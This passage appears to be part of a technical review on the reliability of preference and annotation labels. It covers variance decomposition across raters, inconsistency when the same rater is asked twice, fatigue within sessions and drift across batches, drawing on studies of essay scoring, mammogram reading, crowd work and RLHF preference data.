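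The AI raters differed much more than the two examiners in how they ranked the students. They differed less in severity, so a comparison of average scores would have suggested the opposite. For the stories, the residual, which includes differences in ranking on particular tasks, was 0.311 for the AI raters and 0.068 for the examiners. The AI raters ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well behind the best models, so the 0.71 is weak evidence about AI raters today.

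The human figure is also uncertain, because Song and colleagues had only two human raters and 120 human scores for each kind of task. Shavelson and Webb review simulations in which a stable estimate of a facet's variance required at least eight conditions of that facet, such as eight raters, and a stable estimate of the variance between people required at least 800 observations.

Their data also show how agreement between raters can overstate reliability. On the email task, the examiners' scores for the same text had an estimated correlation of 0.85, but one examiner's score on one email had a coefficient of only 0.54 as a measure of how well a student writes emails in general. The gap comes from the student × task variance of 0.297, which means that students who did well on one email often did less well on the other. When two raters both see that an email is good, their correlation rises,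 even though a different email might have changed the student's rank. Likewise, raters may agree closely about which of two language models answered a prompt better, but their agreement would be a poor guide to which model would win on other prompts.

### Finding the cause of disagreement among annotators

Researchers who label language data have used the theory to identify which sources of disagreement to fix. Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, reanalysed percentages of agreement from a 1991 study in which four teams transcribed the sounds of recorded speech. The level of detail in the transcription accounted for 34 percent of the variance in agreement, the type of consonant for 26 percent, and the team for 0.4 percent. Agreement averaged 89 percent for broad transcriptions and 64 percent for detailed ones.

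Bayerl and Paul concluded that the problem was the task, not the annotators, and they recommended broad transcription with extra training on the difficult consonants. Kappa would have shown only that agreement was low. They suggest computing kappa first and running a G study if it is too low.

Their evidence about the annotators is weaker than their evidence about the task. A small team component means that agreement was about equally high in all four teams. Individuals within each team could still have had their own habits, because the disagreements those habits caused could be about as frequent in every team. Measuring the habits would require the individual transcriptions.

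### What the theory assumes

A D study predicts results for new raters, so it treats the raters in the G study as a random sample of those who might have taken part, which they rarely are. The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that test developers choose their items by expert judgment rather than at random. Shavelson and Webb answer that random sampling isn't necessary as long as the conditions in the study are exchangeable with the ones left out. Raters from one contractor may well be exchangeable with that contractor's other staff, but they are much less likely to be exchangeable with the public.

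The model also assumes that the effects are additive. Suppose Ana and Ben rank all the pairs in the same order, but Ana uses the whole scale from −3 to 3 while Ben stays between −1 and 1. Ben's scores are a shrunken copy of Ana's, and adding a constant to hers can't reproduce them. The difference therefore appears as item × rater variance, as if they disagreed about particular pairs.

Changes over time are harder to handle. Gleser and colleagues assume no order effects, so they treat labels from one Monday as interchangeable with labels from a Monday two months later. But observations made close together tend to be alike. In a classroom study that Shavelson and Webb report, an observer recorded how much of each minute students spent working alone. The correlation was 0.58 between the first minute and the second, 0.34 between the first and the fourth, and −0.12 between the first and the fifth.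 If a rater's standard moves steadily over 20 weeks, a G study can show that the weeks differ, but not that they differ in one direction. Ten repeats within a single week would also share most of their error. Models that let a rater's severity change over time are better suited to such data.

The standard model is for continuous scores, while most preference labels are a choice of A or B. When coded as 1 and 0, these labels vary more by chance on close pairs than on lopsided ones, but the model uses a single residual variance for all items.

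The choice between an ordinary statistical model and one designed for binary data may not matter much for finding the largest component. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used both to decompose the variance in AI models' right and wrong answers to a multiple-choice test. Differences between questions accounted for 72 percent of the variance in the ordinary model and 71 percent in the binary one. But the share due to the wording of the prompt rose from 3 percent to 6 percent, so estimates of small components are less certain.

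### Carrying the idea over to binary comparisons

A mixed logistic model puts the components inside the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the log-odds of choosing A, meaning the logarithm of P/(1 − P), equal the reward gap. The mixed version adds terms for the rater:

log-odds of choosing A = average gap for the pair + rater's lean + rater's departure on this pair

The lean corresponds to the rater component and the departure to the item × rater component. Both are random effects, meaning the model estimates how widely they vary across raters. A residual term is unnecessary because the logistic function already accounts for how much repeated answers to each pair vary by chance.

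Even with this change, there is a limit to how much repeating a query to the same rater can help. Suppose the average gap for a pair is 0.5, so that a typical rater picks A 62 percent of the time, and raters' own gaps are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. About 31 percent of raters then have a negative gap and really prefer B. A developer who picks one rater at random and repeats the query without limit will learn that rater's preference perfectly, but about 31 percent of the time it will be the minority preference. A majority vote of five different raters, each asked once, is about as accurate, and with 101 raters the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 2 percent.

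Leaving raters out of the model can also make results look more certain than they are. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports 18 comparisons, each with 140 judgments, in which people chose between stories by reasoning models and stories by other models. When the analysis allowed for variation between pairs of stories and between raters, only 5 of the 18 confidence intervals excluded an even split. When the analysts resampled the pairs and ignored who had judged them, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on overall preference in at least 99.9 percent of resamples, but this advantage was not statistically significant once they also modelled the raters.

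The analysis of the stories gave each rater only a lean, or random intercept. *Who and What?* (2026) describes a random intercept as a rater's baseline and recommends including one even for tasks that seem objective. But an intercept can't represent the difference between Ana and Ben, who differ over long answers but not over the left-hand side of the screen. The model also needs a random slope, which lets the effect of a feature such as length vary between raters. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used random slopes to let participants differ in how much they favoured each version of a language model.

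*From Social to Individuals* (2018) applies the same idea to all the features of an item. Each rater's weights are a common set plus that rater's own deviations, so how Ben answers the rice question helps predict his answers on other pairs. Deviations that no feature explains are harder to estimate, because separating them from slips takes repeated queries to the same rater.

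## Inconsistency: the same rater asked twice

In a test-retest design, a rater answers a query and later answers the same query, or an equivalent one, again. Disagreement between raters can't explain a changed answer, so the possible causes are slips, fatigue, drift or the lack of a settled opinion. Different versions of the design help narrow down the cause.

The simplest way to ask twice is a hidden repeat, in which an old query reappears unmarked among new ones. A rater who remembers the first answer may copy it, so Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the greeting with scores of 10, 50 and 100, recommend placing at least 20 other items in between. Memory may matter less over months. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), two raters who scored 250 texts again after four months recognised some of them but did not remember the scores they had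 given.

A rater who always clicks on the left looks consistent when a comparison is repeated exactly. Swapping the sides of the two responses reveals this habit, because the rater's preference then reverses every time. Rewording a query tests whether the rater reacts to its meaning or its phrasing, provided that both versions mean the same thing.

| Later query | What a changed answer may reveal |
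|---|---|
| Identical, minutes later | A slip, or no settled opinion |
| Identical, days or months later | Also fatigue on one occasion, or drift |
| Same responses with sides swapped | Also a lean towards one side |
| Same meaning in other words | Also sensitivity to wording |

Measuring one rater's consistency takes many repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 per rater, but a rater who gives the same answer 80 percent of the time in the long run could easily do so on anywhere from 12 to 19 of 20 items.

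Repeats also use up queries that could have gone to new items. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes looking instead for cycles among ordinary comparisons, as when a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If each of the three answers is wrong independently with probability p, a cycle appears with probability p(1−p), or 16 percent when p is 0.2. A direct repeat is more sensitive, giving a different answer with probability 2p(1−p), or 32 percent. Even a rater who answers at random avoids a cycle three times in four when ties aren't allowed. A cycle may also appear only because the rater judged one pair on grammar and another on style.

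### Conflicting scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Neither dataset had enough planned repeats, so the team used an embedding model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. On a scale where 1 means identical, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no rater judged the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the score changes in both datasets. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

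Both figures include gaps that may have been justified. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the responses differed at least slightly, so one may have deserved a higher score. The 673 PluriHarms cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the team judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, while its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which is what the team expected a careful rater to do.

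Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of similar pairs, nearly three times the pooled rate of 19.9 percent. Both figures can be right because raters with more pairs count for more in the pooled rate. Suppose one rater has 8 conflicts in 80 pairs, and nine others each have one conflict in two pairs. The pooled rate is 17 out of 98, or 17 percent, but the median rater's rate is 50 percent.

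But the two figures here seem to come from different sets of pairs. A robustness check in the same paper uses 43,933 PRISM pairs at the 0.9 threshold, and 54.9 percent of them are inconsistent. The paper's average gap of 23.7 points also fits this larger set better. If that gap described the 683 pairs, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by about 59 points or more on average, but the 44 that the team examined closely differed by 35. Pairs in the larger set probably have matching prompts but not necessarily matching responses, since the inconsistency rate hardly changes as the similarity threshold rises from 0.6 to 1. If so, the 56.4 percent rate mostly reflects raters giving different scores to different responses.

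### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The 44 cases are the best evidence in the paper, because the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them using two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so their answer can differ on another day.

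| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct answer about burying a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that a leader of an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

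These counts depend on how the team read the content. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about an exchange, so their classification of all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes follows almost directly from the definition. The geocache scores could equally come from a rater who misread the answer or misplaced the slider, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking.

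The reworded prompts in PluriHarms test constructed preferences more directly. On the three pairs that the team judged equivalent, raters' two scores were within 15 points 70.8 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The share of gaps above 30 points varied by topic, from 5 percent for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 22 percent for two about reverse-engineering an app and 24 percent for the reactor requests. On the four pairs that weren't equivalent, raters scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9 percent of cases.

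### Less consistent raters and lower harm scores

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters judged content less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. They also found that filtering out these raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. If inconsistent raters are also more lenient, averaging won't cancel their errors.

But this analysis measures consistency without having raters score anything twice. The team sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and computed the variance of each rater's scores within a theme. They then divided it by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A rater with a low ratio counts as consistent.

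A rater can get a high ratio by noticing differences between prompts. Suppose five privacy prompts range from mild to serious. Ana scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and Ben scores them 90, 90, 95, 100 and 100. The variance is 800 for Ana and 20 for Ben. If their scores vary equally across the whole dataset, Ben counts as much more consistent, although neither has contradicted an earlier answer. His average is also 35 points higher. Scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary, so the link between consistency and severity could arise even if all raters gave the same score every time they saw the same prompt.

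The 18.6 percent is also hard to reconstruct. In a simulation, the team repeatedly drew five raters to vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 18.6 percent of about 150 prompts, so the reported figure may be the sum of the two. In that case, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11 percent of verdicts. Drawing from a random half of the raters would also change some close verdicts, so the effect of consistency may be smaller still.

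### Inattention, scale use and selection

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone does not explain the conflicts, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks. A larger study supports them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with 60 comparisons per session. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled each time. The analysis covered 404 people who had passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. Depending on the comparison, 6 to 20 percent of their answers differed from the person's own usual choice.

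Answers were less stable when a model of the person's other choices gave the two patients similar scores, and when the person took longer to decide. Careless raters would presumably answer quickly, so indecision fits this pattern better than inattention. The pattern also roughly matches the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts more contradictory answers for close pairs.

Scale use probably explains some of the conflicts in PRISM. A rater who thinks a greeting is fine might score it 50 one day and 100 another. If the rater were comparing two responses, such a change would usually cancel out, just as severity does. Conflicting scores therefore overstate how often preferences reverse. Neighbouring items can also shift scores. One of Gailit and colleagues' raters suspected that, after a run of subjective texts, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next texts as more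 objective than they otherwise would have.

The Estonian study also shows how selecting cases can make raters look unstable. Gailit and colleagues chose 220 of the 250 texts because one rater's score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The two raters' new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ones, but at 0.68 with each other, close to the 0.63 between their original scores across all 1,000 texts. Their agreement in the second round was therefore about normal, and the selection had picked out unusual scores from the first. Ghafouri and colleagues also chose their 44 cases for large gaps, of at least 15 points, so those cases show that large reversals happen but not how often.

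### Which tasks give stable answers

Raters can be almost perfectly consistent on tasks with explicit rules. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert corrected a computer's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents. The documents are formulaic, so the same phrases recurred weeks or months apart, and the expert's decisions about them matched 99 to 100 percent of the time. Recurring phrases are probably easier than the rest of the text, and some matches may be computer suggestions that the expert left unchanged both times.

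Judgments of a single quality can also be fairly stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight raters scored the similarity of two responses at a time, from 1 to 5. On 24 repeats with the responses in reverse order, they gave the same score 19 times for similarity of meaning, 18 for form and 16 overall, and no score moved by more than one point. Different raters' scores for meaning were within one point of each other only 81.5 percent of the time, so at least some of their disagreement probably came from lasting differences in how they judged. Reversing the order tests little here, because favoring the response on one side doesn't affect how similar the two seem.

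Raters can also look more consistent than they are when most items get the same label. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers judged whether uses of "rather than" in scientific papers were annoying. On 80 hidden repeats each, they kept their original label 61 and 67 times (76 and 84 percent). They agreed with each other on 73.6 percent of items, but their kappa was only 0.18 because most uses annoyed neither of them. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 68 percent agreement. At that chance rate, the researchers' kappas with their own earlier labels were roughly 0.26 and 0.50, so one of them agreed only slightly more with their own earlier labels than with the other researcher's.

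*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the closest test to ordinary preference labelling. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer in 51 of them (68 percent). The rate was 74 percent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better", though with so small a sample this difference could be chance. Participants could also choose "about the same", so some of the changed judgements may not have been full reversals.

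These preferences were about as stable as the hardest kidney choices. If each answer independently differs from the rater's usual choice 20 percent of the time, two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68 percent.

| Task | Time between answers | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Latin grammar | Weeks or months | 99–100% identical |
| Easiest kidney choice | Up to two weeks | 94% match the rater's usual choice |
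| Hardest kidney choice | Up to two weeks | 80% match the rater's usual choice |
| Similarity of meaning, from 1 to 5 | Not stated | 79% identical |
| Whether a phrase is annoying | Later in the same batch | 76% and 84% identical |
| Harm of reworded prompts, from 0 to 100 | Not stated | 71% within 15 points |
| Preference between two full answers | Three days | 68% on the same side |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the tasks offer different numbers of possible answers. Still, answers seem most stable when a rule determines the answer or one option is clearly better, and least stable when raters must weigh several considerations. Consistency may also depend more on the task than on the rater. In Ghafouri and colleagues' model of their consistency ratio, differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variance and differences between raters for about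 a ninth. Removing the least consistent raters would therefore leave most of the variation.

### What inconsistency costs

Collecting more labels can compensate for random reversals. Reaching 99 percent confidence under the majority formula takes about 26 answers when the error rate is 0.20, as in the hardest kidney choice, and 12 when it is 0.06, as in the easiest.

Discarding inconsistent answers makes preferences look stronger than they are, because the Bradley-Terry model infers the reward gap from how often raters give the less common answer. Suppose a rater picks response A 75 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1. If a developer asks every query twice and keeps only the answers that match, both answers are A 56 percent of the time and B 6 percent of the time. A then wins 90 percent of the remaining labels, and the fitted gap is 2.2. This rule doubles the gap whatever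 its size.

Non-attitudes do little damage when they lead to random choices. If raters have no preference between two polite greetings and choose at random, the fitted gap is correctly close to zero. The queries are wasted, but the reward model learns nothing false. Non-attitudes mislead the reward model when raters without an opinion share a habit, such as choosing the longer response.

The reworded prompts in PluriHarms show the difference between scattered and one-sided inconsistency. Gaps of more than 30 points were about equally common for the app questions and the reactor requests. The average scores for the two app questions were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual gaps almost cancelled, but the averages for the reactor requests were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would only measure that 15-point difference more precisely. The difference may be partly justified, since one version asked for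 a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, which arguably sounds more dangerous. If the difference is purely an effect of wording, repeating either version will not remove it, and Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that richer noise models could handle it well.

Developers can cancel some rater biases through query design. If each response appears equally often on the left and right, a bias towards the left becomes random noise, which more labels can average out. A bias towards long responses is harder to remove, because a response is the same length on either side.

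## Fatigue within a session

Besides picking the shorter response, as Ana does in her fourth hour, a tired rater might make more slips, answer faster, or keep clicking the same side. On a scale from −3 to 3, she might also move toward the middle, where no score looks badly wrong.

Collecting more labels from tired raters can make up for their extra random mistakes, but it won't correct their growing reliance on response length. Tired raters can even look more reliable if they score closer to zero, the middle of the scale, because their scores are then closer to each other.

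*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) uses the average length of runs of identical answers as a sign of "autopilot" labelling, but attentive raters produce runs too. If successive answers are independent, the average run is about 1/(1 − s) labels long, where s is the sum of the squared shares of each label. That gives 1.5 for three equally common labels and 1.8 for a 60–20–20 split, so runs can lengthen just because one label has become more common. When raters compare two responses randomly placed on the left and right, an attentive rater's runs of "left" and "right" average 2 whatever the responses are, so longer runs are better evidence of inattention there than in labelling.

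A growing reliance on length would show up in an extended Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A = reward gap + b × length difference + c × length difference × hours worked

Here b is the rater's preference for length at the start of the session, and c is how much that preference changes per hour. Ana's habit would make c negative.

### Telling fatigue from practice and order

A fall in accuracy over a session could simply mean that the harder items came last. Shuffling the items separately for each rater prevents this on average. Having half the raters work through the items in reverse is more reliable, because each item then comes early for some raters and late for others. In *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, raters could take breaks, and each group judged 200 comparisons in its own random order. This is a weaker safeguard, because a late comparison was late for everyone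 in the group, so a majority vote wouldn't remove the effect of shared tiredness.

Randomizing the order of items can't separate fatigue from practice, since both build up during a session. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that labelling times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets. If raters learn and tire at the same time, the two effects may cancel and leave accuracy flat. Breaks can help distinguish them, because rest should reverse fatigue without erasing much skill. Randomly assigning raters to long or short sessions is a better way to distinguish them.

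The influence of neighbouring items, which one of the Estonian raters suspected, is a separate problem from fatigue. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a set of course slides, lists fatigue separately from assimilation, which pulls a judgment towards the previous item, and contrast, which pushes it away. Either effect could occur as early as the second item of the day, before raters are tired.

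### Longer shifts and accuracy

The best controlled evidence comes from exam scoring. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four schedules, which differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked without a break. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the speaking section of TOEFL, a test of English. Of these, 5,446 already had a "true" score, which made it possible to measure accuracy as well as agreement.

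Raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were, on average, more productive, accurate and consistent. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions. Overall accuracy was high, which suggests the losses from longer shifts and sessions were modest, but the abstract gives no effect sizes. The study is therefore better evidence that splitting up a long day helps than of how many labels it would save a developer.

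*CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of 10,090 CT scans read by 32 radiologists in advanced training. The error rate rose from 1.1 percent in the first half of the day shift to 2.6 percent in the second half, and from 2.5 to 3.7 percent over the night shift. But the rate in the first half of the night shift was already more than twice the rate in the first half of the day shift, so hours on shift can't fully explain the differences. Lack of sleep or more difficult cases at night may have contributed.

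Another radiology study tested 197 radiologists on mammograms in a workshop and measured specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly called normal. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) notes that specificity was 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. This is weaker evidence of fatigue than it first appears, because the study compared times of day, not hours worked. A radiologist who started at ten o'clock would count as late-morning while still fresh.

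Specificity was back at 81.4 percent in the mid-afternoon and then fell to 74.0 percent. The radiologists may have recovered over lunch, or different radiologists may have read at different times. Specificity was the only one of three measures that varied significantly over the day, and its p-value of 0.027 is above the 0.017 threshold that a standard correction for three tests would set.

Some studies found that people felt tired but did not become less accurate. In *The effect of fatigue on the accuracy of standardized patients' checklist recording*, ten people played patients for up to 21 junior doctors in 12 hours and filled in a checklist on each doctor. Most reported some fatigue, but their checklists matched the video recordings about equally well throughout the day. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a small decline.

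### Standards that move during a session

The largest study of fatigue in expert judgment found no loss of accuracy. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2024) analysed mammograms from 1.07 million women in England. Two of 360 experts independently read each woman's mammograms, and in one arm of the trial the two worked through each batch in opposite orders. The cancer detection rate did not measurably change as experts read 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours.

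The experts recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on, with the rate falling from 4.66 percent at the start to 3.24 percent at the 200th woman, mainly because of fewer false alarms. The average time per woman also fell, from 74 to 55 seconds. Both trends appeared in both reading orders, so a difference between early and late patients is unlikely to explain them.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became less willing to recall women rather than better at seeing cancer. Breaks partly reversed the change. The recall rate started at about 5 percent after breaks of at least eight hours, and at 4.7 percent when the analysis also included breaks as short as 20 minutes.

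A similar change in Norway may have led to some missed cancers. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.9 million readings there and found fewer true and false positives later in a batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues put these falls at about 5 percent for true positives and 19 percent for false positives over the first 100 cases.

A moving threshold could be a bigger problem for preference data than for cancer screening. In England, follow-up tests showed that most of the lost recalls were false alarms. If raters similarly became less willing to flag harmful responses, a developer would usually have no such test to show whether the early or late labels were better.

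Essay scores can also shift. In *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020) gave 28 essays of similar quality to four raters, two of whom marked them in reverse order. The raters scored the last 12 essays higher than the first 16 and wrote fewer comments on later essays. Mahshanian and Shahnazari attribute this to fatigue, but all the essays were on the same topic, so growing familiarity with it may also have made the raters more lenient.

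Their review also describes habituation, which can happen without tiredness. In some experiments, people who repeatedly judged ungrammatical sentences began to find certain kinds more acceptable. Raters who see hundreds of stilted responses might get used to them in the same way.

### Lapses among steady crowd workers

Average accuracy can hide large declines among a few workers. Mou and colleagues looked for such declines in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cat and truck. Average accuracy was 94.9 percent, but 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 pictures and the last 100. Nine of these 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

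If every worker had a constant 94.9 percent chance of sorting each picture correctly, the difference between a worker's scores on the two halves would have a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.949 × 0.051), or about 3.1 pictures. About one worker in the whole group would then show a drop of this size by chance.

But the scores of less accurate workers vary more by chance. If 90 percent of the workers were right 96 percent of the time and the other 10 percent were right 85 percent of the time, the average would still be 94.9 percent, but chance would produce about five large drops. About four of the workers with those drops would probably pass the attention checks, which required eight correct answers out of ten. Chance might account for between one and four of the nine cases. Counting the workers who improved by more than 10 points would help narrow this range, because chance produces as many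 large gains as large drops.

At least one lapse was clearly real. A worker who passed nine of the ten checks fell to about 15 percent accuracy, close to guessing, for around 20 pictures and then recovered. This looks more like distraction than fatigue, because fatigue shouldn't disappear while the person keeps working. Even if all nine drops were real and averaged 20 points, they would lower the whole group's accuracy in the second half by less than a tenth of a point.

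Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found similarly steady quality over much longer periods. They studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who had completed at least 100 tasks of the same type. Between the start and end of each worker's time on the project, average accuracy fell from 97.9 to 96.6 percent for describing images and from 88.4 to 87.5 percent for writing questions and answers about them. Workers who checked other people's answers agreed with the majority 88.1 percent of the time at the start and 89.0 percent at the end, when they were also spending about 25 percent less time on each answer.

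These results are better evidence against lasting decline than against fatigue within a session. The analysis followed each worker across all their tasks, which could be spread over weeks, so someone who tired every afternoon and recovered overnight could show no overall decline. Workers could also stop whenever they liked, and the analysis excluded those who left before completing 100 tasks.

An experiment by the same team, which randomly assigned 1,134 workers to different accuracy requirements, shows how much quitting can matter. In a group of 267 who could see their score and had to keep it at 96 percent, 200 stopped after falling below the limit. Effort can also decline without lowering accuracy. About 7 percent of the workers who described images wrote repetitive phrases that were correct but would fit almost any image.

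### Preference labels for model outputs

There is almost no direct evidence on whether fatigue changes people's preferences between model outputs. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) gives one of the few figures. Fifteen raters compared model responses in three groups of five. Rating quality fell by 0.08 per hour in the group that chose between two responses, by 0.06 in the group that used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 in the group that used sliders for support and opposition.

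Du doesn't define "quality" or give a margin of error for these rates. If quality means the share of correct answers, a rater who started at 84 percent would do no better than chance after a little over four hours, and developers would probably have noticed a drop that large. Because each group had different raters, the gaps between the rates could also reflect differences between the raters rather than between the labelling methods.

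Zamaraeva and colleagues' study of annoying phrases is a cleaner test on a related task, because items came in random order and some were repeated. One researcher's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. The other's was flat within each of two batches but higher in the second. On repeated items, the first researcher changed labels in both directions, and the second rarely changed them. This is some evidence against a large shift within a session, but it comes from two people judging short phrases, which is less demanding than comparing long answers.

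Finding a small effect would take a large study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 73 to 71 percent, a developer would need about 7,900 doubly labelled comparisons from each half of the session, even if the labels were otherwise independent.

### Distress as a possible cause

What raters have been reading might also change their preferences. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay any advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in preference work itself, or from safety labelling that the same workers also do. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

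Even a small shift in labels could matter. Suppose 20 percent of labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. A pair that would otherwise split 50–50 then splits 53–47, which gives the validating response a reward advantage of 0.12. Training the language model can magnify this advantage. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of producing the validating response instead of the other one by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

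Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit plan makes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires developers' private records. The others concern the behaviour of finished models. For example, strong validation should be concentrated in answers to prompts about distress or loneliness. This would be weak evidence about raters because, as the researchers recognise, a company might deliberately train its model to respond this way.

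It would count against the hypothesis if raters' preferences stayed stable within sessions after accounting for topic, model version and changes in guidelines. An experiment would be more convincing than either kind of audit. Developers could randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral prompts for the same number of hours and then give everyone the same comparisons. With hours equal, a difference between the groups would be hard to attribute to ordinary fatigue.

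## Drift across days and batches

A night's sleep should undo most fatigue, but a change in a rater's standard can last longer. Ana's severity may drift, so that she scores every response half a point lower in March than in January. Her accuracy may drift, because she gets better at spotting false claims or stops checking for them. She may also come to interpret the guidelines differently. If they require her to flag medical advice, for example, she might flag only drug recommendations in January but also flag a suggestion to drink more water by March.

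Drift in severity matters most when raters score or flag one response at a time. Like constant severity, it cancels out when raters compare two responses, because it affects both equally. But a change in how a rater interprets "helpful" can reverse which response they prefer.

If Ana drifts alone, she and Ben will usually agree less often, although their agreement rate won't show which of them changed. If they drift together, it may not reveal the drift. Suppose that in January each of them flags 10 of 100 responses, and 8 of those are the same. In March, they flag the same kinds of responses in another 100, but both also flag the same ten additional responses that mention drinking water. They agree on 96 percent of responses in both months, and kappa rises from 0.78 to 0.88, even though half of each rater's flags now follow a new rule. A supervisor's answer to a question could cause such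 a shift, and so could shared working conditions, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call correlated rater state bias.

A check at the start of a project can't rule out later drift. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which observers' records of athletes' behaviour had drifted after one week and after four weeks. The volleyball study itself found no drift over nine months.

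Drift can also start when a project pauses. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study of annoying phrases, one researcher labelled 5.6 percent of the uses in 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, labelled on a different day. The team had analysed the first batch by then, so the results may have influenced the later labels. Because the items came in random order, such a shift raises the rate for every group of papers alike, which makes comparisons between groups more reliable than the rates themselves.

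### Falling agreement in a Setswana project

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* tracks agreement between annotators over about ten weeks. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They started with 65 training tweets and then labelled seven batches of 500. Agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches.

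The study used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, which is 0.2 here. A kappa of 0.92 therefore means that two students gave the same label about 94 percent of the time, and a kappa of 0.60 means they did so about 68 percent of the time.

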